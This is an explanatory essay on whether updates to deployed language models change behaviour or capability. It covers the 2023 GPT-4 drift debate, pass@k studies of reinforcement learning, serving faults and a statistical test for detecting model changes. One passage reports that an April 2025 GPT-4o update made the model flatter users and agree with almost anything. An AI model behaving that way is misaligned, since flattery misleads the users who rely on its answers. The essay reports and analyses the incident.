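Later editions of the AI Index did not cover the subject separately. The technical chapter of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) no longer has a section on the properties of language models, and its table of contents lists nothing on how a model changes after release. The contents of the technical chapter in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) list neither topic. That chapter does cover the reliability of test scores, warning that nonstandard prompting makes comparisons between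 models unreliable. It cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used tests, at a rate of 42% in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It also raises the concern that companies may swap versions of a model on a public ranking site without a public record. These problems concern comparisons between models or versions on a leaderboard, and the chapter does not connect them to the 2023 question of what happens to existing users when a company updates the model behind a familiar name.

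## Can an update change a model's answers without changing what it can do?

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that updates usually change how a model responds but not what it can do, because they fine-tune the model, whereas its capabilities come from pre-training. In slides from October 2023, they wrote that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out GPT-4's capability after the update.

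The advice about prompts fits the code test better than the primes test. June GPT-4 could still write correct programs, but the new formatting hid this. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that neither version could do the primes task, so there was little ability to lose and nothing for a better prompt to recover. That argument would hold even if fine-tuning could destroy abilities.

Neither argument applies to the questions about counting happy numbers, which GPT-4 usually answered correctly in March but usually got wrong in June. The claim that the June model kept this ability rests only on the general argument about pre-training.

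### What would show a real loss

If a capability is something a model can do under some suitable prompt, one convincing success proves that the model has it. One failure proves very little, because a different prompt might work. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say what evidence would establish that a model has lost a capability, but their definition implies that it would have to fail under every reasonable prompt, including prompts that contain worked examples or ask for each step separately.

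Even then, fine-tuning might have suppressed the ability so strongly that no ordinary prompt could bring it out. A small amount of retraining could test this. If a few dozen worked examples restored June GPT-4's accuracy on happy numbers but did little for a similar model that had never had the skill, June GPT-4 had probably kept most of what it needed for the task. If it learned as slowly as the other model, it had lost the ability.

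Narayanan and Kapoor concede that changed behavior and lost capability can affect users in very similar ways, because people put a lot of work into finding prompts that suit their tasks. They write that it is "little comfort" to a frustrated user that the ability still exists but needs a new prompt. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University who had built software on GPT, told Scientific American that developers come to trust a certain behavior, and when it changes without their knowledge, the "whole application" starts misbehaving.

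Misra's colleague Kathy McKeown suggested that Zou's point about the side effects of tuning might apply to GPT-4. She said OpenAI may have put new limits on the model's answers to make it safer, and accidentally made its answers about prime numbers less wordy. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect fine-tuning to have unintended effects. It is still unclear whether those effects can extend to a model's abilities as well as its behavior.

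### Does later training add ability?

Since 2023, companies have come to rely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, another kind of training done after pre-training, for much of their models' skill in mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If this creates abilities that the pre-trained model lacked, Narayanan and Kapoor's premise no longer holds in general.

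*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Its measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor call behavior, and pass@k for a large *k* is a rough measure of capability.

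For mathematics, the researchers compared pre-trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) with versions further trained with reinforcement learning. The further-trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach.

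This supports only half of the 2023 argument. Reinforcement learning added no new abilities in these tests, but the fall in pass@256 means that the trained model solved fewer problems within 256 attempts, which looks like a partial loss of capability. Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model did better than the original at every number of attempts. Distillation is a form of fine-tuning, so in this case training after pre-training did add ability.

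One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. Another language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model did better after reinforcement learning at every number of attempts tested, up to 1,024.

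They also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. If correct reasoning is more likely than faulty reasoning to lead to the right answer, attempts that use it earn higher rewards on average, so training makes them more common. But this doesn't show that the original model could not produce correct reasoning.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the models had reached correct answers by luck. They read each model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the original model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. These samples are small, but the original models also caught up with the trained ones on programming problems, where a program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

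### When training can reach something new

The way the training works helps explain the conflicting results. In a widely used method, the training signal for each attempt at a problem is its reward minus the average reward for all attempts at that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, all attempts at a problem the model never solves get the same reward, so the signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

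Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by using a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model rarely or never solved, trained it on the teacher's solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher supplied some of the reasoning, so the gain did not come from reinforcement learning alone.

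In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation. When they rewarded only the exact words, a model that already produced them about 3.5% of the time learned the quotation, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. When they also rewarded near misses, reinforcement learning could teach a model behavior it had almost never shown.

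Pre-training data for commercial models is mostly secret, so it is hard to tell whether a skill is new. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) avoided this problem by pre-training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% if the training problems were only slightly too hard for the model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue think the two sides of the dispute had tested different levels of difficulty.

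Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that a model may have the component skills for a task and still fail at it. Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings, one that moved the first digit to the end and one that added 3 to the first digit. Each model performed both operations almost perfectly, but in 64 attempts none solved any test problem that combined them. After reinforcement learning, two models still solved none, while the third reached an average pass@1 of 47.6%. Before reinforcement learning, the third model had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once, which gave the training something to reinforce. Qu concludes that whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities depends on what the model can do beforehand.

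Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, attribute the narrowing to fine-tuning on written solutions before reinforcement learning. They pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning to versions saved along the way. When they applied it directly, both pass@1 and pass@32 improved. When they fine-tuned the model on written solutions first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to pre-trained models in mathematics tests and still found narrowing. However, Yue and colleagues allowed far more attempts, and their models' pre-training data may already have included many worked solutions.

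Bansal and colleagues' result for ordinary fine-tuning is more relevant to the 2023 drift. Fine-tuning on mathematics solutions lowered the model's scores on six unrelated tests by an average of 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. This is the kind of side effect that Zou described. The fine-tuning may still have suppressed the model's abilities rather than removed them, since the researchers didn't try to recover the lost points with other prompts or light retraining.

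The 2023 premise is therefore too strong as a general rule. Pre-training largely determines what later training can achieve, but later training can add abilities and make some solutions much harder to reach. These experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and most tested mathematics. They don't show that GPT-4 lost any abilities in June 2023, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained that version.

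### Two later cases with a known cause

Companies have published causes for some later changes. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users found that it had begun to flatter them and agree with almost anything. OpenAI first tried to reduce this by editing the system prompt, and on 28 April it began to withdraw the update. In a post on 2 May, the company attributed the problem to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. The model had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, although some expert testers felt that its manner was slightly off. OpenAI had not intended the change in behavior, and nothing in its account suggests that the model had lost an ability.

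In September 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had given worse answers during August and early September because of three faults in serving, the process of running a trained model and delivering its replies. The first fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. In its worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second sometimes gave high probabilities to words that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions. The third could make the software skip the most probable next word.

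Serving faults fit neither explanation in the 2023 dispute, lost ability or behavior changed by fine-tuning. Anthropic had not retrained its models, but users still got worse answers. Pinning a snapshot would not have protected developers, because it keeps the model the same but not the software and chips that run it. Such faults also make lost ability harder to test for, since a server problem may cause a model to fail under every prompt.

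### Detecting a change from the outside

Users can look for such changes without the company's help. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of whether two sets of replies come from the same model, running in the same way. It works as follows:

1. The tester chooses about 25 prompts and collects around ten replies to each from a reference, such as a published model or the same service at an earlier date. The tester then does the same with the service under test. A temperature of 1 lets the replies vary.
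2. A program compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which their text matches.
3. The program adds the average similarity within the reference set to the average similarity within the new set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.
4. The program shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and repeats the calculation, to find out how large a difference chance alone would produce. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that something has changed.

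The 95% threshold limits false alarms to about 5%. In simulations, the researchers altered models by storing their parameters less precisely, which makes them cheaper to run, or by adding a hidden watermark to the text they generate. The median detection rate was 77.4%, so the test typically missed just under a quarter of the changes. It was much worse at detecting the smallest reduction in precision.

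The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia passages. Fine-tuning on code had changed the model's replies on an unrelated task, though not necessarily for the worse.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, this time with a false-alarm limit of 1%. They flagged 11 for giving replies that differed from those of Meta's published models. Each test cost at most a dollar. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later combined the method with a separate technique for identifying models to test "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models. It reports that one service's supposed GPT-5 differed detectably from the official one on two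 sets of questions. It also warns that passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the result covers only the sampled replies.

The test measures how different the replies are, and an improvement also makes them different, so a detected change is not evidence of a decline. To find a decline, a tester has to grade the answers. When Gao and colleagues compared services on programming problems, the measured difference accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. Two versions of one model gave very different replies, one writing faulty code and the other nonsense, but both scored below 10%. The test would probably have flagged June GPT-4's formatting marks, although its programs had become more accurate.

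Testing for change over time also requires replies from before the change. Chen and colleagues published the replies they collected, so others can still reanalyze them, but trying new prompts requires access to the models. OpenAI set 13 September 2024 as the shutdown date for both 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5. In September 2025, it announced that it would shut down the March version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026, but the announcement did not cover the June version. Without the March version, nobody outside OpenAI can give both versions of GPT-4 the prompts that might have settled whether the June version had lost an ability.
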